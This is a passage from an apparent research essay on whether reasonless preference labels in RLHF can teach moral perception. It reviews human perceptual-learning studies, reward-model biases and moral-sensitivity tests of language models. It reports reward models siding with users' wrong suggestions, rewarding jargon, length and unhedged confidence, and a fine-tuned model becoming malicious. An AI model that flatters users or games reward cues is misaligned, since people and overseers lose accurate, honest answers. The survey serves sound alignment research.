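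Rosedahl and colleagues still see a use for instruction in real skills that are hard to put into words, because a crude rule can give a beginner a start. One rule for reading mammograms is to investigate further if there are five or more specks of calcium in a cubic centimetre of tissue. Experts do much better by judging whether the specks look unusual, which is hard to explain, but a novice who follows the rule will beat chance while she learns the rest through practice. The discs also left a teacher with nothing to point at, because both of their features mattered and a student could take them in at a glance, whereas an X-ray is full of details that don't matter. The experiment therefore shows that words can fail to convey how to combine features, but it offers little evidence about helping someone find them.

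In *Evaluating the effectiveness of different perceptual training methods*, Marris, Perfors and colleagues (2023) found no benefit from pointing out and describing features to learners. They taught people with no medical training to grade the fat in a liver on a seven-point scale from ultrasound images. Expert radiologists named three features they looked for, such as the brightness of the lines around blood vessels. After each attempt, some learners saw only the correct grade, while others also saw arrows and circles marking the three features, with a short description of each. All the groups improved after 90 practice scans, but those who got the arrows and descriptions improved no more than the rest.

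This was a surprise because earlier studies had found that marking the place helped. According to Marris and colleagues, people learning to spot appendicitis ended up closer to the experts when their feedback included annotations than when it gave only the verdict. Novices learning to find hip fractures, whose feedback included arrows to the fracture, reached about 90% in two sessions, compared with 94% for experts. Both tasks involved one place to look, whereas a liver scan has many, and each feature varies by degree.

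When the researchers questioned the radiologists further, they found that the radiologists used more than the three features. A radiologist might first notice from the blood vessels that the machine's gain was too high, which made the whole image too bright. That changed which features she looked at next and what those features meant, so the relevant features varied from scan to scan. The radiologists had given sincere and sensible reasons, but the learners lacked the knowledge the radiologists used to judge when each reason applied.

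This task resembles the baby-shower case more than the others do. In that case, as Toribio's objection implied, pointing at the remark about the leave helps only a learner who already knows why it might matter.

### How much a verdict should reveal

Some psychologists think extra information can hinder learning. Maddox, Love, Glass and Filoteo (2008) compared minimal feedback, which tells a learner only whether she was right, with full feedback, which also names the correct category after a mistake. Full feedback improved learning when the rule could be put into words and made it worse when it couldn't. They suggested that the extra detail encourages people to keep testing verbal rules when they would do better to rely on their sense of how things look.

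In *The Effect of Feedback Delay and Feedback Type on Perceptual Category Learning*, Dunn, Newell and Kalish (2012) doubt that such results show two separate ways of learning. They plot people's accuracy on statable categories against their accuracy on unstatable ones, with a point for each stage of training under each type of feedback. If all the points fall on one rising curve, a single quantity, such as how much people have learned, could explain every difference. They could not rule out a single curve when they analysed the full 2008 data. They could when they analysed the averages, but they trust that result less because averaging over different stages of learning can create a false pattern.

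They also ran the comparison themselves, with four categories. Full feedback raised accuracy on the statable categories by about nine percentage points. It helped on the unstatable ones during the first half of training and hurt during the second, with no overall effect. The difference between the two kinds of category was not statistically significant.

COVIS implies that delaying the verdict by a few seconds should impair learning of categories whose rule can't be put into words, but not of those whose rule can. Dunn and colleagues found this effect when a changing striped pattern filled a five-second delay, but it largely disappeared when the filler was a fixed cross-hatch. COVIS doesn't explain why the filler should matter. The researchers suspect that the striped pattern interfered with people's memory of the disc they had just judged.

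The dispute continued in *The effect of deferring feedback on rule-based and information-integration category learning* (Edmunds, Carpenter and colleagues, 2025), which examined whether the harm from postponing verdicts depends on the kind of category or on the particular pictures used in earlier studies. In *Dual learning systems in talker identification*, people learned to recognise speakers by their voices. Those with full feedback were slightly more accurate at first, but the advantage faded with practice and was gone when the learners heard new recordings.

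The claim that less feedback is sometimes better does little to support preference labels. Full feedback here means giving the correct answer, and a preference label already does that by showing which reply was better. Naming the correct category is also not the same as giving a reason. For the moral case, these studies suggest at most that a learner can hold on to a verbal rule for too long, which good teachers presumably know already.

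In Rosedahl's experiment, the students who heard "more thick than tilted" gained nothing from it, whether or not COVIS is right that people have more than one way of learning categories.

### Training people on pairs

In most of these experiments, people judged one thing at a time. A few trained people on pairs, which is closer to how a reward model is trained.

In *What is the airspeed velocity of an unladen swallow?*, Izydorczyk and Bröder (2023) showed people pictures of birds. One group saw two birds at a time, said which could fly faster, and then saw a blue border around the right answer. The other group saw one bird at a time, said whether it was fast or slow, and then learned its top speed. Both groups practised on the same 12 birds. Afterwards everyone estimated the speeds of those birds and 20 new ones.

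The group that had compared pairs did worse, with a typical error of 30.4 km/h against 22.5 km/h, even though they had done at least 195 practice trials and the others could stop after 120. Much of the difference came from familiar birds, whose speeds the other group could remember. For new birds, the typical errors work out at about 32 km/h for the pair group and 28 km/h for the other. The test also put the pair group at a disadvantage because they had never been shown a bird's speed and had to turn a ranking into numbers, whereas a judge of invitations only has to get the ranking right.

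The researchers also estimated how people reached their answers. Someone can judge a new bird by a rule, adding up what its size and shape suggest, or by remembering similar birds. Both groups relied mostly on memory, but the rule had more weight among those who had compared pairs (25%, against 15% in the other group). This makes sense, because a learner who is told only which of two birds is faster has no speed to remember and has to work out what makes that bird faster.

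Whether that is an advantage depends on the subject matter. Pachur and Olsson (2012), in *Type of learning task impacts performance and strategy selection in decision making*, found that people who learned by comparison made better decisions when each feature added a fixed amount to the answer, while people who learned the values directly did better when the features combined in a more complicated way. Consideration seems to be complicated in this way, since changing a few words about the colleague can make the same reply better or worse. But neither group received reasons, so this is evidence for rating each answer separately, not for explaining the ratings.

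In *Nothing Compares* (2019), a follow-up by Trippas and Pachur, the effects of training on pairs came mainly from the relative feedback. Comparing the features of the two objects didn't seem to contribute, whereas the mixed order of rocks does seem to teach by making differences visible. People don't necessarily inspect a pair carefully just because they see both objects together.

Before the experiment with the arrows, Marris and colleagues had also trained one group to grade single livers and another to compare two. Learners in the second group saw scans of two livers, read the two grades, and matched each grade to a liver. The pairs became harder as the learners improved. After 400 trials, the average error on single scans had fallen by about 0.7 of a grade in the first group and by only about 0.3 in the second. The experts' average error was 0.75, and both groups' errors were still well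 above that.

Several things besides the pairing could explain this. The second group saw half as many images of each liver and practised a different task from the one in the test. They had become good at the task they practised, and could usually distinguish livers two grades apart, but this didn't fully carry over to grading a liver on its own. An assistant trained with RLHF also faces a change of task, because the labels are comparisons of finished replies and the assistant has to write a reply.

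The most encouraging result for learning from pairs comes from *Perceptual learning in the identification of lung cancer in chest radiographs* (Sha, Toh and colleagues, 2020). Over four sessions, novices looked at two chest X-rays, decided which one contained a tumour, and indicated where it was. They improved, and the improvement carried over to X-rays they had never seen, which is the kind of generalisation a defender of preference labels needs. But having to locate the tumour meant the novices were already searching for a particular thing in a particular place, whereas a rater's choice of reply B doesn't require the model to show which words in the prompt made that reply better.

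### Judging without an answer key

Some of this probably applies to moral learning. If Horsey is right that people learn unconsciously only about features they attend to, there is no obvious reason why learning from wincing faces and awkward silences should be different. Good contrasts also seem likely to help. Someone could teach a volunteer a good deal about condolence letters by mixing good and bad ones in a sensible order.

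Other results carry over less well because the features involved are only signs of the right answer. The shape of the bump indicates that a chick is male, and a sexer can use it expertly without knowing why the sexes differ there. But letting the colleague stay away without explaining herself is part of what makes reply B considerate. Someone who favours such replies only because they are usually preferred is treating this feature as a sign, and will choose the wrong reply for a colleague who needs somebody to insist that she come.

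The greatest difference is how people find out who is right. Chick sexers could look inside a doubtful chick, and a geologist can presumably test a rock. Marris and colleagues had no objective measure of the fat in the livers they studied, so they used the average grade from five experts. They dropped the scans on which any expert was more than one grade away from that average, which left 386 of 505. A developer could filter moral comparisons the same way, but would lose many of the cases where noticing is hard, perhaps including the baby-shower invitation. A learner trained on the remaining comparisons could at best match the experts' consensus.

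One of Biederman and Shiffrar's pictures shows that a consensus can be wrong. All five professionals called the bird a male, but it was a female photographed from an angle that made a concave bump look convex. The researchers knew this because the picture came with the bird's true sex. If the professionals' verdict had been the answer key, a novice who saw the bump correctly would have been marked wrong and given a reason to distrust her eyes. A moral case has no such independent check, so a learner who disagreed with the consensus could only point to what she saw and explain her reading of it, and that would help if someone listened.

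## What models learn from comparisons without reasons

A trainee who has drawn the wrong lesson from her supervisor's verdicts may not know it, so asking her what she learned may not help. Researchers can examine a reward model more directly. They can lengthen a reply without adding content and check whether its score rises, and they can compare a model's internal activity before and after training.

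### The cues reward models pick up

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, tested five cues that can make an answer look better than it is: length, list formatting, jargon, agreement with the user and vagueness. For each cue, a language model rewrote answers to strengthen the cue, then rewrote the results to remove it, so that both versions had been rewritten. People judged 100 pairs per cue, with three judgements on each pair. The researchers compared the majority's choices with those of four reward models trained on the same public preference dataset.

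Across the five cues, the reward models' choices conflicted with the majority's 39.4% of the time. They did worst on jargon and vagueness, where the rate was over half. But a strong leaning isn't always a mistake, because people sometimes share it. Both the reward models and people usually favoured the version with a list, and they disagreed on only about 15% of those pairs.

The training data contained some of the same tendencies in a weaker form. In a sample of 2,500 pairs, raters picked the reply with a list 65.5% of the time when the other reply had none. For jargon, the figure was 54.4%. Bharadwaj and colleagues think reward models amplify such small imbalances, but part of the apparent amplification may come from the test. If two answers differ only in jargon, even a tiny weight on jargon decides every comparison the same way, so the share of wins shows the direction of a model's preference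 but not its strength. A tiny weight can still do harm in RLHF, because the assistant can add a little jargon to everything it writes.

The worked update for the baby-shower label reduced the weight on exclamation marks, but real reward models can have the opposite bias. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) lists a bias towards exclamation marks, as in "Sure!", alongside biases towards length and multiple paragraphs. *SteerRM* (2026) reports that many reward models do little better than guessing on the hard setting of RM-Bench, a benchmark that controls for style.

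A bias toward agreeing with the user matters more for the moral case than a bias toward certain formatting. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) took questions that a reward model could answer correctly and added a wrong suggestion from the user. The five reward models tested then favoured the wrong answer 24% to 63% of the time. The highest rate came from an older model, but one of the four newer ones reached 58%. The models may have learned some of this from raters. In the rewritten pairs of Bharadwaj and colleagues, reward models favoured agreeable answers slightly less often than people did. General-purpose language models acting as judges chose the agreeable answer about 75% to 85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people.

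Fein and colleagues also found a bias against admitting doubt. All five models scored a wrong answer higher without "I'm not entirely sure" than with it, and their accuracy fell by an average of 22.6% when the correct answer began with such a phrase. The questions had known answers, as in school mathematics. If the bias carries over to moral cases, it would penalize the restraint the teacher wanted in the baby-shower lesson. Replying "I don't know why your colleague was away" would be more accurate than assuming a miscarriage, but could score lower.

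### What happens when developers remove a cue

One remedy is to add comparisons in which the reply with the cue loses. Bharadwaj and colleagues took pairs in which neither reply showed the cue, rewrote the losing reply to contain it, and trained the reward models on the new pairs. The average rate of conflict with human judges fell from 39.4% to 32.5%. It fell most for vagueness (22.8 percentage points) and jargon (17.1), and by only 3.4 points for length. It rose slightly for lists and agreement, which the researchers attribute to overcorrection. That explanation makes sense, because the added cue appeared only in losing replies, so the new pairs could teach the models to penalise it even where it did no harm.

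Fein and colleagues instead changed the reward model's internal activity. They averaged it separately over long and short versions of correct answers, took the difference as the "direction" for length, and subtracted each answer's component along that direction before the model computed its score. In the older model, the correlation between length and score fell from 0.61 to 0.07, while average accuracy on a general benchmark hardly changed, from 70.1% to 69.3%. The newer models needed the opposite correction. Their developers had trained them on data curated to stop them favouring long answers, and the models now sometimes scored a short wrong answer above a long correct one.

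The same technique failed for agreement. Whenever it made a model less likely to side with users who were wrong, it also made the model less likely to side with those who were right, or caused some other problem. The researchers conclude that agreement is entangled with useful information in these models. This is probably true in moral cases too, since the user who asked for a cheerful invitation had a legitimate wish.

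Fixing one problem can also cause another. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a small Llama model with a reward that penalized length. Its average answer shrank from 204 to 170 tokens (words or pieces of words). But its expressed confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, and its accuracy on open-ended trivia questions fell from 56% to 41%. Training without the penalty caused neither change. One plausible reason is that a model penalized for length drops its hedges, and reward models tend to score unhedged answers higher.

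Lamparth and colleagues proved that tests on a fixed set of answers cannot always reveal such a shift, even if the testers know the true quality of every answer. The harm appears only in the answers the newly trained assistant writes. To detect it, developers have to train an assistant on the corrected reward, or at least use that reward to select among its answers, and then measure other cues as well as the one they meant to remove. None of the 30 published remedies the researchers surveyed came with this evidence. Some may still have worked, and 12 reported better results from the trained assistants.

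Reply length can also be linked to moral judgement. Lamparth and colleagues analysed 14,375 replies from eight language models to Reddit posts about a conflict in which other users had judged the poster to be at fault. Replies that took the poster's side were about 125 characters shorter than the rest, after allowing for the model and the post. A developer who rewarded short replies might therefore unintentionally reward telling people they had behaved well. In the experiment with the length penalty, though, the model did not become significantly more likely to give in to users.

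### Looking for the reasons in the labels

Even when raters give no reasons, researchers can look for what the winning replies have in common. An early attempt, *Inverse Constitutional AI* (2024), used language models to turn preference labels into written principles. In *What's in My Human Feedback?* (2026), Movva, Milli and colleagues applied a more systematic method to seven preference datasets. They represented the meaning of each reply as a long list of numbers, then subtracted one reply's list from the other's. A small network learned to describe each difference, typically using about four of 32 features. GPT-5 named each feature, for example "uses emojis", based on the pairs in which it was strongest. Finally, the researchers estimated how much each feature changed a reply's chance of winning when length stayed the same.

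On average, these features achieved 67% of a reward model's improvement over guessing, a little more than written criteria achieved for fiction in the study by Spangher and colleagues. What raters preferred also varied by dataset. On Reddit, jokes and slang helped a reply win, while Anthropic's raters disliked flippant jokes. On LMArena, a website where visitors vote between chatbots, refusing a request cut the chance of winning by 31 percentage points, and the refused requests were often for something harmful. When Movva and colleagues reversed up to 1,000 of those labels before training a reward model, its accuracy on a safety test rose from 8.9% to 46.2%. Guessing would have scored 25%.

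Giving the method the user's prompt as well as the two replies did not improve its predictions. Movva and colleagues suggest that replies often repeat the important details of the prompt, as when a travel answer begins by mentioning the budget. This is discouraging for the baby-shower case, because Reply B doesn't mention the colleague's leave, and shouldn't. Comparing only the replies could show that raters like invitations with a way out, but not that the way out mattered because of the remark about the leave.

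Some raters in one dataset, Community Alignment, had written explanations for their choices, so the researchers could check their features against real reasons. A language model judged that 60.4% of these explanations matched at least one of the features present in the pair, compared with a chance rate of 33.3% for features picked at random from those that were absent. The labels therefore contain information about why people chose, but about four in ten explanations matched none of the features present. The researchers point out that raters' explanations can also be wrong, so a mismatch doesn't always mean the method failed.

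A feature may accurately predict raters' choices without being the reason for any of them. In Community Alignment, emphasising sustainability cut a reply's chance of winning by 34 percentage points. Three-quarters of the raters described themselves as centrist or left-leaning, so they were unlikely to be hostile to environmental concerns. Movva and colleagues read the examples and concluded that sustainability wasn't relevant to what the users had asked. A rater may have rejected a reply because it didn't answer the question, but a reward model could learn to penalise mentions of the environment even where they are relevant.

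An average can also hide disagreement among raters. Raters in the same dataset strongly favoured lists over paragraphs on average, but the researchers estimate that 18% of them preferred paragraphs. If a developer attached "it uses a list" as the reason for every label in which the list won, some of those raters would be recorded as favouring lists when they prefer paragraphs.

### Guessing a reason for each choice

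Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *Debiasing Online Preference Learning via Preference Feature Preservation*, tried to infer a reason for every label. They worried about repeated training, in which an assistant writes answers, a scoring system picks the better ones, and the assistant learns from those picks. With each round, the most common preference can crowd out the others. Their method has four steps.

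1. GPT-4o reads a prompt, two replies and the label, and infers what probably decided the choice. It must pick one option in each of five areas: style, tone, harmlessness, background knowledge and informativeness. Under style, for instance, the options are clarity, conciseness, format, vividness and consistency.
2. Five small classifiers learn to predict these features from the prompt alone.
3. For new prompts, the program adjusts the predictions so that each feature comes up as often as it did in the original labels.
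4. A language model turns the features into instructions. The assistant writes two answers under differently worded versions of these instructions, a score derived from the assistant itself picks the better one, and the assistant trains on that choice.

After four rounds, the assistant won 15.2% of comparisons with GPT-4 on a benchmark that corrects for length, against 14.2% for a similar method without the inferred features. Its answers were half as long. On a separate test, its accuracy at identifying the more harmless of two answers rose from 47% to 73%, and its accuracy on honesty rose from 63% to 81%. Both declined under the rival methods.

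These results don't show that GPT-4o guessed the raters' reasons correctly. When the researchers assigned features at random, the win rate was 11.6%. Predicting the features from the prompt raised it only to 12.5%, and the rest of the gain came from keeping each feature as common as it had been at the start. The method may therefore work mainly by preserving variety. It also depends on a fixed list of features, so a rater who picked reply B because it let the colleague stay away would have to be recorded as caring about a certain tone or about harmlessness.

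Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026), in *From Weights to Words*, let people correct the guesses. If a student chooses Brown University over Penn State, they point out, we assume that the small classes appealed to her, not that Brown comes first in the alphabet. The standard preference model makes no such assumption, so the researchers took the assumptions from a language model. For moral dilemmas, the procedure went like this:

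1. The researchers drew pairs of actions from a collection of everyday dilemmas, some of them similar and others very different.
2. A language model wrote reasons for choosing each action.
3. It condensed the reasons into ten themes, including moral integrity, social harmony, privacy and adherence to tradition, and described what a high or low value on each would look like.
4. It compared actions on each theme, and the Bradley–Terry formula turned those comparisons into scores.
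5. The researchers represented each action as a list of 4,096 numbers and found the direction in that space that best matched each theme's scores.

The program then had to learn only how much weight a person gave to each of the ten themes, and could ignore every other difference between the actions.

In the experiment, 450 people each made 20 choices about which of two actions was more ethical or understandable. Some made only the choices, without giving reasons. For these people, the program was 8.1 percentage points more accurate with the ten themes than with ten random directions at predicting choices it hadn't trained on. Random directions are a weak baseline, but the themes also did better than the ten directions along which the actions varied most, which a computer can find without any words.

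After every choice, other participants saw three guesses about what had mattered to them. Letting them keep or delete each guess raised accuracy by a further 4.5 points, and letting them regrade the guesses raised it by 2.3. The corrections helped most after the first few choices and less as choices accumulated. These results are encouraging for someone who relies on verdicts, but the program was choosing among themes that a language model had already derived from written reasons.

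A parallel experiment with films shows why a person's approval of a stated reason doesn't prove that the reason guided their choice. Deleting wrong guesses didn't improve the predictions, but participants still preferred the description of their taste that included their corrections. Do and Thomas's learners were similarly mistaken about what had helped them. Still, with this kind of feedback the program recovers a reason that a particular person has accepted, unlike a feature that GPT-4o assigned without asking.

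### Before and after training

A model could learn to give better answers without changing how it represents the situation, much as M was polite to D even while she thought poorly of her. Researchers have compared models' internal activity before and after training to see whether training changes these representations or only the answers.

*How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, 2025) compared models that had only learned to predict text with versions that had gone through post-training, the later training that turns them into assistants. A pattern of internal activity that separates true statements from false ones was nearly the same in both. The pattern for refusing a request was different, and the earlier pattern had only a limited effect in the finished assistant. Factual knowledge stayed in the same places, though some of the model's representations changed and new ones developed. This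 evidence suggests that the model could tell true from false before anyone rewarded it for honesty, and that post-training changed the internal activity behind refusals. But post-training usually includes fine-tuning on example answers, so preference labels may not be responsible for the change.

Sinha, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models*, studied the preference stage of training on its own. They trained three small models that already followed instructions, using six methods on each and versions of one dataset. They then fitted a probe, a simple classifier that uses a model's internal activity for two replies to predict which one is labelled as preferred in the dataset. If training had made the preferred qualities more distinct inside the model, the preferred reply should have become easier to predict.

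It did for two of the methods, KTO and GRPO. KTO, which had the best results, learns from single answers marked good or bad rather than from pairs. PPO, the algorithm most associated with RLHF, left the probe's accuracy roughly unchanged. DPO, a popular method that trains the assistant directly on pairs without a separate reward model, made the probe less accurate on two of the three models. So did ORPO, which also cut one model's score on a general test from 6.33 to 2.12 out of 10. Scores on that test barely moved with the other five methods, even where the internal changes were quite different.

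So preference training sometimes changes a model's representations and sometimes barely does, depending on the method and the model. The researchers adjusted relatively few parameters, and heavier training might change more. If the preferred replies in the dataset tend to be longer, a probe can succeed by detecting length, so a better probe result isn't evidence of better moral perception. Neither Du nor Sinha and colleagues tested whether a remark like the one about the colleague's leave influenced a model more after training than before.

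### Choosing among concepts the model already has

Du's result about truth fits a favorable view of preference labels. A language model learns from novels, advice columns and many emails between colleagues before any rater sees its answers. On this view, the model already has a concept of considerateness, and labels only have to get it to use that concept when it writes. *Direct Hidden-State Alignment* (2026) describes a related line of research, which asks how much additional information is needed to elicit abilities a pretrained model already has.

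This view would explain how labels can accomplish so much. Nobody could build the concept of considerateness from ten labels, but ten well-chosen ones might pick it out if the model already has it. On this view, the model is also in a better position than Gomes's novice, who had never heard elegance.

Some evidence suggests that the concepts are available to models. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) found a feature inside a reward model that responds to ethical considerations such as privacy, respect and responsible communication, and that tends to be active in the answers people prefer. GPT-4o labeled the feature from examples, so the label may overstate what the feature detects. In a study by Wojtowicz and colleagues, a language model easily listed sensible reasons for either side of a moral dilemma, and the themes it produced predicted what people chose.

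But the model also has concepts of length, confidence and agreement, and labels can select those just as easily if those qualities tend to appear alongside consideration. In *The Anatomy of Alignment* (2025), researchers trained a model on preferences with a method that showed which interpretable features the training relied on. The training relied more on features of style and formatting than on features related to honesty.

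Wojtowicz and colleagues explain why having the right concept may not protect a model from this. When someone asks a language model why a person made a choice, it draws on what it has learned about people and gives a reasonable answer. But when the same choice becomes a training example, the update to the model's weights isn't limited to reasonable explanations. They cite earlier research on fine-tuning, rather than preference labels, in which a model trained to write insecure code began to behave maliciously in conversations unrelated to code. The model presumably had the concept of a careless programmer, but the training examples didn't limit it to that explanation of the insecure code.

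Better comparisons largely fixed this for vagueness and jargon, so a defender of labels can argue that they would fix the rest. That argument is harder to make for agreement. A user's wrong suggestion was enough to make the reward models score another answer above the correct one, even though Fein and colleagues had kept only questions that each model could get right by itself. A lack of knowledge therefore can't explain the mistakes. In the same way, a reward model judging the invitation could contain everything needed to recognise that the colleague may be grieving, and still give the higher score to the reply that sounds most like what the user asked for.

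## Whether language models notice what matters morally

Researchers can also test a model from the outside, by giving it a case and asking what matters in it. They call perceptual moral skill measured this way "moral sensitivity." Most tests of models' moral abilities don't measure it, because the people who wrote the cases had already picked out what matters.

One published case concerns Emma, who reviews technology for a large online audience. A popular company sends her a product that she finds poor and possibly harmful to users. She must choose between criticising it publicly, which could damage the company's reputation, and keeping quiet to protect her relationship with the company. The reader only has to weigh these considerations, because the case has already picked them out. Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025), in *Discerning What Matters*, call such cases pre-highlighted. The writer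 includes only details of obvious moral importance, uses morally loaded words like "steal" and "save", and ends with an explicit choice. Readers also assume that a short story mentions things for a reason, so they take every detail to be relevant.

In this style, the baby-shower prompt would say that the colleague had lost a pregnancy and ask whether the user should still invite her. John would do well on a subway case written this way, because he would read that a passenger needed a seat.

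### Tidy cases and untidy ones

Kilov and colleagues began with 12 tidy cases from four published collections, including Emma's and the Heinz dilemma. Six language models and 22 members of the public said which features of each case mattered, how much and why, what the person should do, and what else would be worth knowing. The researchers kept the best human answer to each case. Then 590 raters compared pairs of answers, and the researchers used the Bradley–Terry formula to turn those choices into scores.

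A second experiment used everyday stories from an unpublished collection. GPT-4o removed morally loaded words and added irrelevant details, and a moral philosopher chose the best 12. In one, Ethan visits a home to see whether it is suitable for a rescue cat. It is a warm day after rain. Boxes and bags cover the floors, a train goes by and dogs bark. The three young children are thin, wear threadbare clothes and try to hug him. He reports that the home won't do for a cat, and his boss tells him not to tell anyone else what he saw. The story never mentions neglect. A reader has to see that the children matter more than the cat, and also that thin children in old clothes may simply be poor.

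This time professional philosophers also answered, and 586 new raters compared the answers. The table shows the chance that a rater would prefer the model's answer to the lay person's, calculated from the scores for identifying morally relevant features.

| Model | Tidy cases | Untidy cases |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58% | no clear difference |
| o1 | 56% | no clear difference |
| DeepSeek V3 | 54% | 47% |
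| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 53% | 41% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | no clear difference | 45% |
| Llama 3.3 | no clear difference | no clear difference |

On the tidy cases, no model did significantly worse than people on any question. On the untidy ones, Claude and Gemini were also worse than people at judging how much each feature mattered, but no model was worse at giving reasons or reaching a conclusion. The models therefore seem to be weaker at noticing what matters than at reasoning about it. The philosophers did no better than the lay people on any question.

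The drop is real but modest, and noise may not explain all of it. The two experiments used different stories, different human answers and different raters, who were mostly North American in one and mostly British in the other. The tidy cases had been public for some time, so they may have been in the models' training data. The researchers picked the best human answers by hand, so the models were compared with better than average people. The raters were members of the public, who could reward an answer for mentioning the children only if they agreed that the children mattered.

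The moral issue is also easy to spot in some of the untidy cases. In one, a dying woman asks her grandson to have her life support switched off. The story includes irrelevant details, such as her blue hair and the cold room, but it ends with the question of whether he should follow her request.

A more basic limitation is that questions such as "What features of this situation should Ethan consider?" cued everyone who answered to look for what mattered. If someone had asked John what mattered in the subway car, he might have looked around and seen the woman's discomfort. A user who asks an assistant for a cheerful invitation gives it no such cue.

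### The same case with and without noise

Several of the same researchers later tested newer models with a different method. Kilov, Guyot and colleagues (2026), in *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs*, had GPT-5.4 write 1,000 cases about issues such as harm, fairness and loyalty, in settings from families to institutions. They gave eight models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, clean and noisy versions of each case and asked them to identify all the morally relevant features. The noise was a sad, neutral or happy story placed before the case, an unrelated chat, or irrelevant details in the case.

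In one case, the Patel family meets every New Year to read a letter from their eldest relative and divide up the care of ageing family members. Anika wants to skip the ritual and pay an agency. Her father says the tradition teaches younger relatives their duties, while she feels it pushes unpaid work onto the same women every year. The noisy version adds that Anika is a nurse, a clock ticks, chairs creak, a spoon taps a glass in the kitchen, and her mother sighs softly.

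Suppose a model's list for the clean version includes "women do most of the unpaid care" and its list for the noisy version includes "unequal burden on female relatives". A program called an embedding model turns each phrase into 4,096 numbers, so that phrases with similar meanings get similar numbers. For each feature on one list, the researchers found the closest match on the other, scored how similar the two were (1 is the maximum), and averaged the scores. If the noisy list also included "the clock is ticking", nothing on the clean list would match it well and the average would fall. They compared the lists in both directions, so a clean-list feature missing from the noisy list would also lower the score.

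To learn what a low score looks like, the researchers compared lists for unrelated cases. Their average similarity was 0.57 to 0.69, depending on the model, while clean and noisy lists for the same case averaged 0.80 to 0.86. A much smaller model scored close to the level of unrelated cases under several kinds of noise, so the measure can detect failure. In 34 of the 40 combinations of model and noise, noise changed how many features the model listed. The researchers think it mostly affected how finely the models divided up the same content, though they can't rule out that the measure missed real moral differences.

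#### Stable and possibly wrong

Kilov and colleagues point out that a model could be perfectly stable without noticing anything if it answered every case with "fairness, harm, duty and respect". But such a model's lists would match as well for unrelated cases as for related ones. The eight models' lists matched more closely for related cases, which is good evidence that the models were responding to the particular case.

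A high score is not evidence that a model responded well, because a model that overlooked the unpaid work in both versions would also score highly. The researchers rely on earlier comparisons with people to show that models do well on clean cases, but those comparisons tested older models. An average can also hide the loss of one crucial feature. If nine features out of ten matched at 0.86 and the best match for the unpaid work was 0.60, the average would still be 0.83.

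The noisy version of the Patel case also states Anika's complaint about unpaid work outright and ends by spelling out what she must decide. A model has to ignore added details such as the clock, but it doesn't have to find the moral problem itself. Two experts checked 30 of the noisy cases and agreed almost completely that the added details were irrelevant. But one detail added to the Patel case is the mother's sigh, which comes just after the story says that the same women end up with the work. Joan would probably notice that sigh and wonder about it, and a model that did the same would lose marks.

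Kilov and colleagues' 2025 and 2026 studies mostly measure different things, although they present the 2026 result as contrary to the earlier pessimism. The first tested whether models' answers were as good as people's, and the second tested whether noise changed a model's answers. A model's answers could stay the same when noise is added and still be worse than people's. The studies do conflict over whether noise causes models to miss things. The 2026 study is better designed to test this because it compares two versions of the same case, though its models are also newer. Having people rate the newer models' answers about Ethan's visit would help to settle whether these models now notice as much as people do.

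### Whether the explanations are rhetoric

A model that names the morally relevant features may only have learned how people talk about moral problems. Kasat, Singh and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* that training gives models the language of mature moral reasoning without the substance. They call this moral ventriloquism.

Researchers gave 13 models six classic dilemmas, including Heinz's, and had other language models sort more than 600 answers into Kohlberg's six stages of moral development, which run from fear of punishment to universal principles. About 86% of the models' answers fell in the top two stages, compared with the researchers' figure of roughly 20% for human answers. Only 10% of the models' answers fell in stage four, which centres on rules and social order, compared with half of human answers. The average stage varied little between dilemmas, from 5.28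 to 5.61.

This shows that models sound like moral philosophers, which is not very surprising given how much moral philosophy is in their training text. A model has no obvious reason to pass through the stages of a human childhood. Two answers at the same stage can also be quite different, since someone who appeals to principles in every dilemma can still see that one concerns a broken promise and another a hungry family. Because answers score higher on Kohlberg's scale when they state principles, we would learn little from it about a model that noticed as much as Amy did when she thought about Heinz and his wife.

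Kasat and colleagues' more worrying finding is that some models gave high-stage reasons for choices that fitted a lower stage, which shouldn't happen if the reasons guided the choices. In most models, though, reasons and choices agreed fairly well. It is also unclear what makes a choice low-stage. Kohlberg graded people's reasons, not their choices, because people at any stage can defend either stealing the drug or leaving it alone.

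The claim that alignment training produced the rhetoric has even weaker support. Models with different kinds of training did not differ significantly in their average Kohlberg stage, although those trained mainly for coding used a more limited moral vocabulary. Kasat and colleagues call their evidence correlational and acknowledge that it may be circular, because the language of Kohlberg's highest stages resembles what raters reward.

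*Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?* (Samway, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2025) provides better evidence that stated reasons can mislead. In 640 dilemmas about whom a self-driving car should save, models that reasoned before choosing appealed mostly to duties and fairness, such as protecting the vulnerable. When they chose first and explained afterwards, they appealed more to outcomes, such as the number of lives saved. So the reasons a model gives depend partly on when someone asks for them, and the morally relevant features it lists may too. Changing a feature and checking whether the model acts differently would be a better test than asking the model to name it.

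### Training on moral comparisons

All of these studies examined finished models. A few researchers have trained models on moral comparisons themselves, and their results are mixed.

*Histoires Morales* (2025), which introduced a French dataset of moral stories, had the quickest success. It used DPO, which trains directly on preference pairs, to make a Mistral model favour either moral or immoral actions. The effect was visible after 84 pairs, and after 840 the model almost always favoured the kind of action it had been trained to favour. This fits the view that labels select a concept the model already has. But the model only had to favour one of two actions that the story writers had supplied.

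Duarte-Vasquez, Thapa and colleagues had much less success in *Training Ethical Language Models via Reinforcement Learning from AI Feedback* (2026). They used ETHICS, a benchmark of short scenarios grouped under five approaches to ethics, and Flan-T5-XL, a small and rather old model.

1. They fine-tuned the model on 3,000 scenarios with the correct verdicts.
2. Gemini 1.5 Pro compared pairs of written justifications and picked the better one in each.
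3. They trained a small reward model for each approach on those choices.
4. They used the reward models to train Flan-T5-XL further by reinforcement learning.

On new virtue-ethics scenarios, the model's accuracy was 55% before training, 79% after fine-tuning, and 56% after reinforcement learning. On everyday morality, the figures were 52%, 63%, and 52%. Replacing the reward models with a large language model that scored answers directly didn't help.

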